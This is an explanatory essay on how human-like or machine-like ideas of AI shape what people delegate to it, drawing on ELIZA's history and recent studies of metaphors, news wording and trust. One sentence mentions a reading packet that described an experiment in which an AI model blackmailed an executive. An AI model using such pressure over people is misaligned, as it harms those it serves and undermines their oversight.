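# How ideas of AI as human-like or as mere machinery affect what people hand over to it

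## Two pictures of AI and the decision to delegate

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people once thought needed a human mind, such as translating a letter, reading a scan or writing a program. People who use it have to decide which jobs to hand over. They rarely know the system well, so they rely on some idea of what kind of thing it is. Two recurring ideas are that AI is something like a person, with understanding, intentions and perhaps feelings, and that it is only machinery. Either idea can lead someone to trust a system too much or too little, and both affect what people fear from AI and whom they blame when something goes wrong.

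A *conceptual model* is a person's or institution's idea of what an AI system is, which they use to predict what it will do. A nurse who thinks of a triage program as a junior colleague expects it to warn her when a case is unclear, while one who thinks of it as a thermometer expects the same reading every time. *Framing* is describing or presenting AI in a way that suggests one conceptual model over another. Anthropomorphic framing gives the system human traits, while mechanistic framing describes it in terms of its parts and operations. Mechanistic framing becomes reductive when the speaker infers from the parts that nothing more needs explaining.

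Both language and product design can present AI as human-like. *Anthropomorphic description* means talking or writing about a system in human terms, as when a newspaper reports that a chatbot "decided" to lie. *Anthropomorphic design* gives the system itself human-like features, such as a name, a voice or the word "I". A journalist can change only the description, while a company can quickly change the design, so evidence about one does not automatically apply to the other.

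*Delegation* means letting an AI system do a task or make a decision that a person would otherwise handle. Delegation and reliance are behaviours, whereas trust is an attitude. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments on AI-assisted decisions, Raees and Papangelis (2026) insist on this difference because people may have to use a system they distrust, or may trust one highly because its answers match their own opinions. In the experiments they review, people over-rely when they accept wrong advice and under-rely when they reject right advice. They rely appropriately only when they tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. Accepting everything from a very accurate system gives good results, but Raees and Papangelis count it as compliance, not appropriate reliance. They screened 729 search results and kept only 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance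 by what people did.

People often delegate a task before there is any output to inspect, so a coarser definition of *appropriate reliance* is more useful for delegation. It means relying on a system where it does better than the alternative, and not elsewhere. *Overtrust* is trusting a system more than its performance on the task warrants, and *undertrust* is trusting it less than its performance warrants.

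### How developers make a large language model

Most of the AI systems that people now talk to are large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers start with a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. They split text into words and pieces of words, and have the network assign a probability to every possible next piece. A training procedure then adjusts the numbers so that the piece that actually came next would have received a slightly higher probability. After training on trillions of pieces, the network can continue almost any text, such as a recipe, a legal brief or a family argument.

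That does not yet make the network an assistant. Given a question, it may produce more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. So developers train it further, using example conversations in which an assistant answers well. They also reward answers that human raters or other models score highly, and correct solutions to problems that a computer can check. The result is a fairly stable character that uses the word "I", declines some requests and has a recognisable manner.

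Developers then connect the model to tools. When its output contains a request to search the web, run a program or send a message, the surrounding software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's next input. A model that works on a task through many such rounds is called an *agent*.

Both pictures are partly right. People who call the system machinery are right that each step is arithmetic and that developers could have trained it to be curt instead of friendly. But the network also learned from an enormous record of people explaining, arguing and consoling one another, and developers then deliberately shaped its character, which supports seeing it as person-like. Asking what an agent is trying to do also helps predict its behavior, because an agent that meets an error will often try another route.

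People go wrong when they assume things about the model that its training does not imply, such as that it tires of long documents as a human reader would, or that it is as exact as a pocket calculator. The software usually picks each next piece of text partly at random from the probable ones, so the same question can bring two different answers.

### A simple rule for handing over a task

Suppose a task is worth *V* when it comes out right, an error that slips through costs *E*, and checking costs *K*. Having a person do the task yields *H*, after that person's pay and that person's own mistakes. If the system succeeds with probability *p*, delegation beats the human alternative when

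*pV* − (1 − *p*)*E* − *K* > *H*.

Solving for *p* gives (*H* + *E* + *K*) / (*V* + *E*) as the break-even chance of success. If an office needs a summary of a contract, and *V* is $100, *E* is $300, *K* is $10 and *H* is $60, the break-even chance is 370/400, or 92.5 percent.

Nobody in the office knows *p*, though, so they use their own estimate of the chance of success, which depends on their conceptual model of the AI. If they believe it is 97 percent when it is really 85, they delegate and gain $30 per task on average, half of what the human would have brought in. If they believe it is 80 percent when it is really 97, they keep the task and gain $18 less on average than if they had delegated.

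A mistaken belief about an AI's accuracy does damage only when the believed and actual accuracy fall on opposite sides of the break-even point. For an internal memo where an error costs $20, that point drops to 75 percent, so a person who thinks the AI is right 80 percent of the time and one who thinks it is right 97 percent of the time will both delegate. A change of wording could therefore shift people's stated trust considerably without changing what they hand over.

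The rule is crude because it treats success as all or nothing and requires people to know in advance how much harm an error would do. It also leaves out how people estimate the system's chance of success on a task they have never seen it do, such as adding up invoices when they have only seen it write a good letter. Someone who sees AI as human-like may reason as they would about a colleague and assume that what is hard for people is hard for AI (human projection). Someone who sees AI as a machine may rely on the rule of thumb that machines are objective and accurate (the machine heuristic). Either view can make the estimate too high or too low.

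| | AI as something like a person | AI as nothing but machinery |
|---|---|---|
| **Overtrust** | A man with chest pain gets a warm, attentive answer from a chatbot, takes it for a doctor's concern and does not call one. | A payroll clerk sends out figures from a chatbot without adding them up, because computers do not make mistakes in arithmetic. |
| **Undertrust** | A landlord pays someone to search 400 pages of letters for one promise, because nobody could read that much carefully in a minute. | A shopkeeper works through a supplier's email with a dictionary, because a program that predicts words cannot follow what a letter means. |

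Swapping one picture for the other therefore won't reduce overtrust in every case. The man with chest pain would be safer with a more mechanical idea of the chatbot, but the payroll clerk would be safer with a less mechanical one.

### ELIZA

People have worried about human-like programs since the first chatbot. In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations in English. The paper *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) explains how it worked. The program scanned each sentence the user typed for keywords, which could be ranked. The highest-ranked keyword determined which templates the program used to take the sentence apart and assemble a reply. Given "It seems that you hate me", the program matched "you" and "me", kept the words between them, and printed "What makes you think I hate you".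 It would have handled any other verb the same way. The word "everybody" outranked "I", so if a user complained that everybody laughed at him, the program asked whom in particular he had in mind. When it found no keyword, it printed a filler such as "Please go on" or returned to something the user had said earlier. The largest dictionary anyone had tried with it held about 50 keywords.

The keywords and templates were stored in a separate file called the script. The famous one, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist in the style of Carl Rogers, who let clients do most of the talking. Weizenbaum picked this setting because a therapist can seem to know nothing about the world without arousing suspicion. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. Because patients read meaning into the replies,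 the program did not need to understand the conversation.

Weizenbaum reported that some users were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. The following year, in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) added a story that is still told about the program. His secretary had watched him work on it for a long time and knew it was a machine. She asked to try it, typed a few sentences, and then asked him to leave the room. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he concluded that brief contact with a simple program could "induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The tendency to read understanding into a program's words is now called the ELIZA effect.

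ELIZA had a human-like design, but Weizenbaum described it about as mechanistically as an author can. The program had a woman's name, used the word "I" and printed that it was sorry to hear a user was depressed. Weizenbaum opened his paper by predicting that anyone who understood how the program worked would move it from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the shelf for curios. His secretary had watched him develop it. If the story about her is what it seems, knowing how it worked did not cancel the effect of its design on her.

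The story of the secretary who wanted Weizenbaum to leave while she typed to his program may not be quite what it seems. His 1967 paper says newcomers were told to imagine a problem of the kind one takes to a psychiatrist, pretend to be talking to one, and under no circumstances leave the role. He had therefore asked for some of the intimacy that startled him. Typed sessions in those years also left a printed record, as Berry (2023) points out in *The Limits of Computation*. A secretary typing personal matters beside her employer had reason to want him gone, whatever she thought of the program. Weizenbaum's daughter Miriam has objected to the story on similar grounds, saying that her father mistook a human need to be heard for stupidity.

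Historians who have gone through the MIT archives also raise doubts about the record. Berry and Ciston (2024), in *Weizenbaum's Secretary*, note that later writers often merge the secretary with the "young lady" of the dialogue that Weizenbaum published, and they speculated that the women might be composites. In a printout from March 1965, the user hopes to get along with her father. By 1966 the line referred to her mother instead, and the wording was smoother. In a later update, Berry and Ciston wrote that they now believe they know the secretary's name, which makes it more likely that she, at least, was real.

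Recent research also casts doubt on the usual account of the program. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues that Weizenbaum meant to build a research platform rather than a chatbot. In his account, Weizenbaum wanted to study conversation between people and machines, and how interpretation and misinterpretation work, but the program's fame obscured that purpose. Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025) count at least five major versions, with scripts for teaching mathematics and for psychiatric research alongside DOCTOR, and report evidence that MIT and Harvard used later versions for teaching. The evidence for mass delusion is thin, because Weizenbaum published anecdotes and did not count how many users reacted in each way or compare them with users of a less human-like program.

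### Weizenbaum's case against delegating some decisions

Weizenbaum connected ELIZA with delegation in 1966. He wrote that people increasingly made important decisions in response to computer output, and that whoever interpreted that output had to judge how far to believe it, much as ELIZA's user did. He saw "a certain danger" in how little machinery it took to create an illusion of understanding, and perhaps of sound judgment too.

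Weizenbaum was slower to object to automated therapy. Psychiatrists around Boston pressed him to develop DOCTOR for patients, and in an interview that Berry and Ciston quote he called them "instant converts". But in 1967 he said only that psychotherapy was not his field, that the material might conceivably lead to something, and that technical problems would in any case delay real use for a very long time.

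By 1976 he had replaced his technical objection with a moral one. Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) quotes his central contrast. He thought it appropriate to let an autopilot hold an aircraft on course. Engineers could also build a system that interviews psychiatric patients and prints their profiles with charts, but he denied that this settled whether anyone should use it. In a passage that Berry quotes, he wrote that computers can make judicial and psychiatric decisions, and may even get some of them right, but always "on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

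His first reason was that people know some things only because they have a body, or because other people have treated them as human beings, and a symbolic version of that knowledge loses part of it. He also distinguished deciding, which a machine can do by computing which option scores highest, from choosing, which he reserved for people. Finally, as he had warned in 1972, once an institution acts on "what the machine says", no human is responsible for the decision any longer, and the people affected have no basis for challenging it.

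Weizenbaum's objection does not depend on computers staying weak. Front Porch Republic notes that he was willing to grant that a computer might develop a sense of itself, and even to consider it a kind of animal. In terms of the delegation rule, he thought no value of *p* would be high enough for tasks involving respect, understanding or love, so he was not disputing anyone's estimate of it. One can try to fit this into the rule by making *V* depend on who does the work, much as a letter of condolence is worth less to a widow who learns that nobody wrote it. But the rule would then still allow people to delegate these tasks if the benefits were large enough, and Weizenbaum meant to prohibit it.

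He also distrusted such sums because they treat delegation as reversible. In a passage reprinted in Rough Type's *Eliza's world*, he observed that once an organisation has built a computer deeply enough into its workings, it can no longer remove the computer without fatal damage. If an office tries out the contract summaries for a year and lets its summarisers go, it no longer has the *H* it started with.

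The obvious objection is that *H* is already close to nothing for some people. Someone who cannot afford a therapist, or faces an eight-month wait, is not choosing between a program and a person. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, called Weizenbaum's stance "moralistic and incoherent". Front Porch Republic cites a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media in which over half of US teenagers regularly used AI companions, and 31 percent of those users found talking to them at least as satisfying as talking to people. Weizenbaum's argument is about what people ought to do, so the survey does not refute it, but his defenders now need to explain what these users are losing.

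His answer was that they may have lost the means to notice. He held that computers had strengthened an older pressure on people to take "an ever more mechanistic image" of themselves (quoted in Berry). At the same time, most people do not know how computers work, and can explain what a computer does only by analogy with their own thinking. Together, these habits make people and computers seem alike. A psychiatrist who regards himself as an information processor following rules has described his work in terms that a program can satisfy, and a patient who shares that view will see the program as the psychiatrist's colleague. Here the machine picture is applied to people, and it affects the delegation rule through *H*, which then leaves out whatever the patient gained from being heard by another human being before anyone estimates how well the program performs.

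## What people take AI to be, and whether wording changes it

Weizenbaum believed that most people could explain a computer only by analogy with their own thinking. Americans now draw on many more analogies. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked people to complete the sentence "AI is like ..." with the best metaphor for how AI works. They told participants they wanted to know how people thought about AI, not whether they were right. They recruited about 1,000 Americans in each of 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024 through Prolific, a website for paid studies. The sample matched the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and education. After dropping 276 answers that ChatGPT appeared to have written, the researchers had 11,790 metaphors.

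Software grouped the metaphors by meaning, and the researchers merged the groups by hand until 20 remained. Tools, such as calculators and Swiss Army knives, and brains each made up 10 percent of the answers, followed by search engines (9 percent), assistants (8 percent), robots (8 percent) and computers (7 percent). Only 57 people, or 0.5 percent, called AI a thief. Objects (tools, search engines, computers, libraries and mirrors) add up to about 35 percent, and human roles (assistants, children, teachers, friends and thieves) to about 17 percent. Many of the other answers fit neither category, such as those comparing AI to a genie, a god, the ocean or a dog learning tricks.

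People who see AI as human-like and people who see it as a machine can both be fairly realistic about its faults, so the noun alone is a poor guide to what they expect from it. One participant likened AI to a personal assistant who could take over certain tasks but was prone to mistakes. Another described a genius friend without much emotional capacity. Someone who chose a calculator warned that the output might arrive in the wrong format.

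### Warmer, more human-like and less competent

Cheng and colleagues also scored every metaphor for human-likeness, warmth and competence. To score human-likeness, they replaced "AI" with a blank and checked whether a language model gave "he" or "she" a higher probability than "it" of filling it. "He is a teacher" is more usual than "It is a teacher", so the teacher metaphor counts as human-like. To score warmth and competence, they turned each metaphor into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured whether it was closer to words for warmth or coldness, and for competence or incompetence.

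Over the period, the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34 percent and average warmth by 41 percent, while average competence fell by 8 percent. More people compared AI to a teacher, a friend or an assistant, and fewer to a computer or a search engine. The direction of these changes is more informative than their size, because warmth scores run from −1 to 1 and a 41 percent rise from a low starting point can be a small change. The method also treats every metaphor as the person's own view of AI, but someone who wrote "assistant" in 2024 may only have been repeating the word companies use for their products.

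People's metaphors for AI were related to their trust in it, though not strongly. Frequency of use, age, gender, ethnicity and the month of the survey together accounted for 12 percent of the variation in trust. Adding the metaphors and the scores for warmth, competence and human-likeness raised that to 21 percent. Frequent use was the best single predictor, followed closely by warmth and competence, while human-likeness was a much weaker one. People who compared AI to a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and those who compared it to a thief trusted it less.

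Differences between groups also suggest that seeing AI as human-like does not automatically lead people to trust it. Women and non-binary people chose more human-like metaphors than men did, yet women trusted AI less than men did. Older people also chose more human-like metaphors than younger people, and they trusted AI more, even though their metaphors implied less competence. Participants of colour scored higher than white participants on human-likeness, warmth, competence and trust.

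None of this shows whether people trusted AI before they saw it as human-like. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may come to trust it and then start calling it a friend, or may have trusted it because it seemed like a friend. Cheng and colleagues say their data cannot settle the matter, but they still advise designers and business leaders to be careful with figurative language because it may affect how people use AI. That advice would matter much only if readers met a good deal of human-like wording and it changed their minds.

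### How often journalists write that AI "knows"

In a study published in November 2025, Jeanine Aune and Jo Mackiewicz of Iowa State University worked with two colleagues to search news articles for sentences that pair "AI" or "ChatGPT" with mental verbs such as "learns", "means" and "knows". They used News on the Web, a collection of more than 20 billion words of English-language journalism from 20 countries. According to SciTechDaily's *Does AI Really “Know” Anything?* (2026), the most frequent pairing for AI was "needs", with 661 instances, and for ChatGPT it was "knows", with 32. Aune and Mackiewicz had expected to find human-like language all over the news, and Aune told Draisey (2026), in *Iowa State University researchers dive into language that humanizes AI systems*, that the result was "the exact opposite".

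Many of the pairings were not human-like at all. "AI needs large amounts of data" is much like "the car needs gas". In "AI needs to be trained", the obligation falls on whoever does the training. "AI needs to understand the real world" comes closer to describing a person, and the researchers concluded that human-likeness is a matter of degree. Mackiewicz told Draisey that strict lists of forbidden words are therefore a mistake, because writers have to think about how a particular audience will read a phrase.

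The raw counts make the habit look rarer than it is. The 20 billion words cover every subject, so the counts should be compared with the number of sentences about AI. A search for two names also misses sentences in which "the chatbot" or "the model" decides something. News is also edited, and the Associated Press, whose style guide many newsrooms follow, discourages writers from attributing human emotions to AI models. Mackiewicz noted that people who post on social media generally follow no such guide, and her team did not study their posts.

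Shardlow, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language*, got a very different result by counting human-like description of any kind. They marked up a year of news articles about language technology and summaries of research papers from the field's main conference, and found such description in 88 percent of the articles and 74 percent of the summaries. They then trained a classifier on these examples and ran it over the field's whole archive. The degree of human-likeness had risen at every conference and journal they examined.

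These findings are compatible. A thousand-word article counts toward the 88 percent if it contains a single anthropomorphic phrase, and that phrase need not be one of the pairings that Aune and Mackiewicz searched for. Someone who follows AI news probably sees such phrases often, but only a few at a time.

### Matched passages with and without human-like wording

Critics have long argued that such wording misleads. The linguist Emily Bender, for example, objected to the word "hallucination" for a model's false statements because it implies that the model perceives things. Research on other subjects gives the worry some support. Cheng and colleagues cite experiments in which people who read a description of crime as a virus infecting a city favoured rehabilitation more than people who read a description of it as a beast. Until recently, though, few researchers had tested whether wording similarly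 affects what people think of AI.

The most thorough test so far is *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took three published articles about large language models and three about recommendation systems, the software that suggests films on Netflix or products on Amazon. From each set they made a seven- or eight-page packet of explanatory passages that neither praised nor attacked AI. Then they edited each packet into two versions with the same content.

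Their edits followed two rules. The first was to replace verbs that people associate with humans with plainer ones, so that a model "produces" content where it had "crafted" it. The second was to make people the actors, so that they use a system to do something instead of the system doing it by itself. Where the human-like packet said that nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", the plain packet referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Recommendation systems were "smart engines" in the human-like packet and "complex sets of algorithms" that companies use in the plain one.

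The researchers recruited Americans without a background in computer science through Prolific between January and May 2026. Everyone answered a survey, read one packet and answered a second survey. A short comprehension test followed each article, and the researchers dropped anyone who got fewer than seven of the nine questions right, which left 815 of 900 people. The surveys covered five topics:

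- **Responsibility.** Participants read about harms involving AI, such as a restaurant chatbot that gives a customer wrong information about allergies, and ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by how responsible each was.
- **Loss of control.** They said how far they agreed with statements such as that people may no longer be able to turn off very advanced systems.
- **Replacement of workers.** They predicted whether AI would equal human doctors and teachers in 10 to 20 years, and said which they would prefer by then.
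- **Safety testing.** They judged how much testing can do to prevent flaws and harm.
- **Effect on society.** They said whether AI's influence is mostly positive or mostly negative.

Some topics had several measures, so there were 13 outcomes. For each one, Hou and colleagues compared how much the two groups of readers' responses had changed. For example, if readers of the human-like version became 0.3 points more worried on average and readers of the plain version 0.2 points, the estimated effect of the wording would be 0.1 points.

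### What a Bayes factor adds

An ordinary significance test cannot distinguish between an experiment that shows there is little effect and one that is too small to show anything. Either way the result is "not significant". Hou and colleagues therefore used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predicted the data:

*Bayes factor* = *P*(data | there is an effect) / *P*(data | there is no effect).

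A value of 10 means the data were ten times as probable if there was an effect as if there was none, and 1/10 means the reverse. Researchers usually treat anything between 1/3 and 3 as inconclusive.

Evidence for "no effect" can build up as more data are collected. Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 70 percent of the time. After 10 tosses with 5 heads, the data are 2.4 times as probable with the fair coin, which is inconclusive. After 20 tosses with 10 heads, they are 5.7 times as probable, which is moderate evidence that the coin is fair. But if the alternative is a coin that lands heads 51 percent of the time, the same 20 tosses favour fairness by a factor of only 1.004. This ratio, called a Bayes factor, can therefore count against an effect of a certain size while leaving a much smaller one entirely possible. Because the result depends on the effect size researchers expect,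 it matters that Hou and colleagues repeated their analysis with that size halved and with it increased by half, and got much the same results.

### Content changed views, wording mostly did not

With the two technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect of wording on 12 of the 13 outcomes. The evidence was inconclusive for the other outcome, whether AI will match human teachers.

The results for individual outcomes were more mixed. For recommendation systems, ten outcomes favoured no effect and three were inconclusive. For language models, seven favoured no effect and five were inconclusive, including the AI system's share of responsibility and loss of human control, where critics of human-like wording would most expect an effect. The remaining outcome, again about teachers, gave weak evidence for an effect, but one weak result among 13 could easily occur by chance.

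The questions about preference come closest to a decision to delegate. Participants said whether they would rather have an AI system than a human doctor manage their treatment in 10 to 20 years, and whether they would want AI systems or human teachers as children's main teachers. For both questions and both technologies, the evidence favoured no effect.

To check whether people would change their minds about AI after less than an hour of reading, the researchers gave another group (97 people after exclusions) a packet about the dangers of AI. It included an interview with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, about why he had left Google, and an account of an experiment in which a model blackmailed an executive. These readers' views of AI's effect on society became more negative, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a real change, and their faith in safety testing fell,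 with a Bayes factor of 37. People can evidently change some of their views in a single sitting, and the survey can detect it.

The check has limits. The question about society was the same before and after the reading, but the questions about safety testing were not, so some of the drop in faith may come from the change of questions. (The comparison between wordings avoids this problem because both groups answered the same questions.) Even the frightening packet did not clearly change views about loss of control, and the evidence was against any change in how much responsibility people assigned to users and developers. The check shows that the survey can detect a large effect of content, but not that it could detect a small effect of wording. With about 360 readers of each version, a study like this would usually detect a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of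 how much people vary), but would usually miss one of a twentieth.

Hou and colleagues also looked for a feedback loop, in which people who read human-like descriptions start writing them. Before and after the reading, participants described a picture of someone talking to a chatbot, and a language model counted the human-like phrases. For the packets about language models, the researchers found strong evidence that the wording people read did not affect the wording they used.

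### Choosing between two products

Wording might affect trust in a particular product even if it doesn't change opinions about AI in general. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation*, tested this with 954 people, mostly from South Africa and the United Kingdom. They invented eight pairs of products, such as two drones or two legal advisers, and wrote a human-like and a plain pitch for each product, both under 80 words. Participants saw one randomly chosen product from each pair described in human-like wording and the other in plain wording. They then said which product they would trust more for their own use, which would give its users better output, or both.

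People chose the human-like version for their own use 2,544 times out of 4,985, or 51 percent, compared with the 50 percent expected if wording had no influence. If the choices are treated as independent, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points either way, so the wording is unlikely to have shifted more than two or three choices in a hundred on average.

Preferences differed from the average for some products and age groups. People leaned toward the human-like version of both personal assistants, and did so again when the researchers repeated the study with a different kind of human-like language. They preferred one legal adviser in human-like wording and the other in plain wording. Age was the only personal characteristic that mattered, and the pattern is hard to interpret. People aged 61 to 65 strongly preferred human-like descriptions and those over 65 strongly preferred plain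 ones, but the groups had only 26 and 37 people. Testing this many products and subgroups will produce a few differences by chance. The result for personal assistants is the most credible because it appeared in both studies.

Participants' comments help explain why changing a few words in a pitch had so little effect. They wrote about what could go wrong. One was more willing to trust AI with moving goods than with moving people, and another preferred a product that dealt with hobbies to one that dealt with money. Some relied on beliefs they already held about computers, such as that computers handle numbers better than text.

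Plain wording also misled some readers. The plain description of an email assistant called its artificial intelligence "automatic pattern matching", and one participant trusted the assistant with their data "more than any AI". Another wrongly believed that a legal adviser did not use neural networks, which the plain version called "weighted networks", and expected it to be more accurate as a result. These readers distrusted AI and trusted the products because they did not recognise them as AI. Such cases are a problem for proposals to replace human-like vocabulary altogether.

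Participants had to choose one of two products even if they distrusted both, so their choices show only which one they trusted more. If human-like wording raised or lowered trust in AI products as a whole, it would have affected both products in a pair, and their choices would not have shown it.

### Videos of machines, tools and companions

Telling people outright what kind of thing AI is has a clearer effect. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, made three videos of under five minutes, with the same narrator, introduction and ending. The middle parts drew on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between predicting a thing from its physical workings, from what it is designed to do, and from the beliefs and goals one attributes to it, which he called the intentional stance. One video explained the machinery that produces text, another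 explained which tasks language models suit, and the third presented them as possible companions with intentions of their own.

In November 2024, 470 Americans watched one of the three videos or none, then rated from 1 to 7 how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, from remembering things to feeling tired. The companion video raised the ratings and the other two did not. Its viewers gave cognitive capacities such as reasoning an average of 5.00, against 4.47 for everyone else, and emotional capacities 2.15, against 1.62. Ratings for bodily capacities stayed near the bottom of the scale in every group. The difference remained after the researchers removed the five capacities that the companion video had mentioned, so viewers were not just repeating what they had heard.

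Trust followed a different pattern. People who had watched the tool video trusted the models' output most, at 4.77, and those who had watched the companion video, which made models seem most human-like, trusted it least, at 4.31. People who had watched the machine video, which gave a mechanistic account of language models, felt more positive about them than people who had watched nothing, although some critics of AI recommend such accounts as a way to reduce enthusiasm.

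Nine months later Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and added a test of behaviour. The companion video had the same effect on beliefs about mental capacities. Participants also answered eight hard factual questions, such as whether one can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal in Jamaica, with help from a fictional language model called Theta. The researchers had prepared Theta's answers so that half were wrong. Half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones contained a contradiction, such as a statement that diving was possible followed by one that the authorities had banned it.

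The videos made almost no difference to how often people agreed with Theta. Agreement ranged from 74.4 percent after the tool video to 76.6 percent after the companion video, a gap easily small enough to be due to chance. Participants did notice contradictions, following 85 percent of the consistent answers and 62 percent of the inconsistent ones. Whether an answer was true made no reliable difference, which is unsurprising because the researchers had picked questions that few people could answer.

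The machine video did have one specific effect. Its viewers followed only 57 percent of the inconsistent answers, a larger drop than in the other groups. Chen and colleagues suggest that thinking of models as machines may help people stay alert, which is plausible outside the laboratory, where a contradiction is often a sign of error. In this experiment, though, inconsistent answers were right as often as consistent ones, so being more suspicious of contradictions did not help viewers tell right answers from wrong, as appropriate reliance requires.

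### Why the videos worked and the passages did not

Chen and colleagues changed people's beliefs with a short video, but Hou and colleagues' eight pages of text changed almost nothing. The most obvious explanation is that people in both experiments responded to what they were told about AI, and only the videos differed in that. A narrator who presents language models as companions is making a claim about them, whereas Hou and colleagues kept the claims the same and changed the verbs.

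The two teams also asked different questions. Chen and colleagues asked whether models have intentions or memories, while Hou and colleagues asked about jobs, blame and the good of society, but never whether a model thinks. Hou's readers may have come to see AI as slightly more human-like without this affecting their other opinions. That would fit Chen's results, in which participants who watched the companion video attributed more of a mind to language models but relied on Theta no more than the other participants did.

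On the evidence so far, the way AI is presented can change how people think of it but have little effect on how much they rely on it. However, Chen and colleagues tested only low-stakes factual questions, with answers written in advance. They did not test whether people who see a model as a companion would ask it for medical advice or confide in it.

### Repeated exposure

In all these experiments, the researchers measured the immediate effect of one exposure. Their participants had already been reading and hearing about AI for years, and 89 percent of those in Hou and colleagues' study had used a chatbot. Perhaps human-like language had already shaped their views so thoroughly that one more passage, whether human-like or plain, could not change them. Or perhaps such language never had much influence, because people judge AI by what they have seen it do. In either case, a single reading would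 produce the same null result.

Cheng and colleagues found that metaphors for AI became more human-like over 16 months, which fits the idea of a slow build-up. But during that time many people also began using products that call themselves "I" and answer politely, so the change may owe more to anthropomorphic design than to how AI is described. Aune, Mackiewicz and their colleagues also suggest, but did not test, that rare phrases may have an outsized effect because they are memorable.

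The effects of repeated exposure also may not simply add up. In Chen and colleagues' follow-up, some participants answered the factual questions before they rated the models' mental capacities. Among those who had watched the companion video, working with Theta's answers lowered the average cognitive rating from 5.83 to 5.41. Ratings also fell among people who had watched the tool video. Theta was unusually unreliable, so a better system might not have had this effect. Still, people who use AI regularly keep getting evidence from their own experience, which may outweigh what they read. Average cognitive ratings were lower in August 2025 than in November 2024, although the models had improved in the meantime.

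A proper test would have to last for months. Researchers could, for instance, give volunteers a browser extension that rewrites news about AI, describing it in human-like terms for half of them and in plain terms for the rest, and then compare which tasks each group hands over to AI. They would need a great many volunteers, because a small effect on beliefs would change only decisions that were already close, though in a large country that could still be many decisions.

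## Judging AI by what is hard for people

People who use AI have to guess how it will do on new tasks from how it did on earlier ones. They are used to making such guesses about other people. They expect an accountant who solves a difficult tax problem to be able to add up a restaurant bill, and they wouldn't take the tax problem to an accountant who got the bill wrong. AI systems often break this pattern. ChatGPT could pass an MBA course in operations management and still miscount the letters "r" in "strawberry". The roboticist Hans Moravec made a similar observation in 1988, that high-level reasoning took computers relatively little computation and basic perception took a great deal.

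In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) built a mathematical model of human projection, the habit of judging AI by what is hard for people. They tested it in three experiments, one with a chatbot that parents already used.

### One ability, measured on a human scale

The model describes someone who wants to predict how often a worker, human or AI, will succeed. This person assumes that the worker has a single level of ability, *θ*, and that every task has a level of difficulty, *δ*. The chance of success, *p*(*θ*, *δ*), rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Harder tasks also separate strong workers from weak ones more sharply. In symbols, if *θ*′ is greater than *θ* and *δ*′ is greater than *δ*, then

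*p*(*θ*′, *δ*′) / *p*(*θ*, *δ*′) ≥ *p*(*θ*′, *δ*) / *p*(*θ*, *δ*).

A matching condition covers failures, where easy tasks do most to separate the weak from the strong.

Suppose a strong student answers 95 percent of easy questions and 60 percent of hard ones correctly, while a weak student answers 80 percent and 15 percent correctly. A teacher thinks a new student is equally likely to be strong or weak, then sees her answer one question. If she gets a hard question right, the probability that she is strong rises from 50 to 80 percent, but if she gets an easy one right, it rises only to 54 percent. If she gets a hard question wrong, the probability falls to 32 percent, and if she gets an easy one wrong, it falls to 20 percent. The strongest evidence is therefore a right answer to a hard question or a wrong answer to an easy one. This reasoning is sound for students, and the people who score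 standardised tests use similar models.

Projection enters when someone applies the scheme to AI without knowing what AI finds hard. Dreyfuss and Raux write the difficulty that a person perceives as

*λδ*<sub>H</sub> + (1 − *λ*)*δ*<sub>A</sub>,

where *δ*<sub>H</sub> is the task's difficulty for people, *δ*<sub>A</sub> is its difficulty for the AI, and *λ* is the degree of projection. At *λ* = 0 the person judges the AI by its own strengths and weaknesses. At *λ* = 1 the person uses the human scale alone.

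They also offer a reason *λ* would be above zero. A person starts by guessing that AI difficulty is close to human difficulty, then gets noisy hints about the actual AI difficulty. The best way to combine the two gives the starting guess a weight of *λ* = *σ*<sub>s</sub>² / (*σ*<sub>s</sub>² + *σ*<sub>H</sub>²), where *σ*<sub>s</sub> measures how noisy the hints are and *σ*<sub>H</sub> measures how loosely the person thinks AI difficulty follows human difficulty. Someone who knows little about AI gets very noisy hints, so they should rely heavily on human difficulty.

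### Predicting ChatGPT's test results

In their first experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 multiple-choice questions from TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics, to adults on Prolific and to ChatGPT 3.5 (the August 2023 version). They defined a question's difficulty as the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT answered 82 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 67 percent for the average person. But it got roughly a fifth of the questions wrong at every level of difficulty, and difficulty explained only 0.2 percent of the variation in its results.

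They then asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's chance of success on ten of the questions, and another 222 to predict a randomly chosen person's chance. Participants first tried each question themselves, and they earned money for accurate predictions. The researchers told neither group about the other and never mentioned difficulty.

Participants expected ChatGPT to do better than a person at every level of difficulty, but they also expected its accuracy to fall as questions got harder for people. On average, they gave it about a 90 percent chance of answering the easiest questions correctly and 65 percent for the hardest. Its actual success rate was roughly the same across levels, so they overestimated it on easy questions and underestimated it on hard ones.

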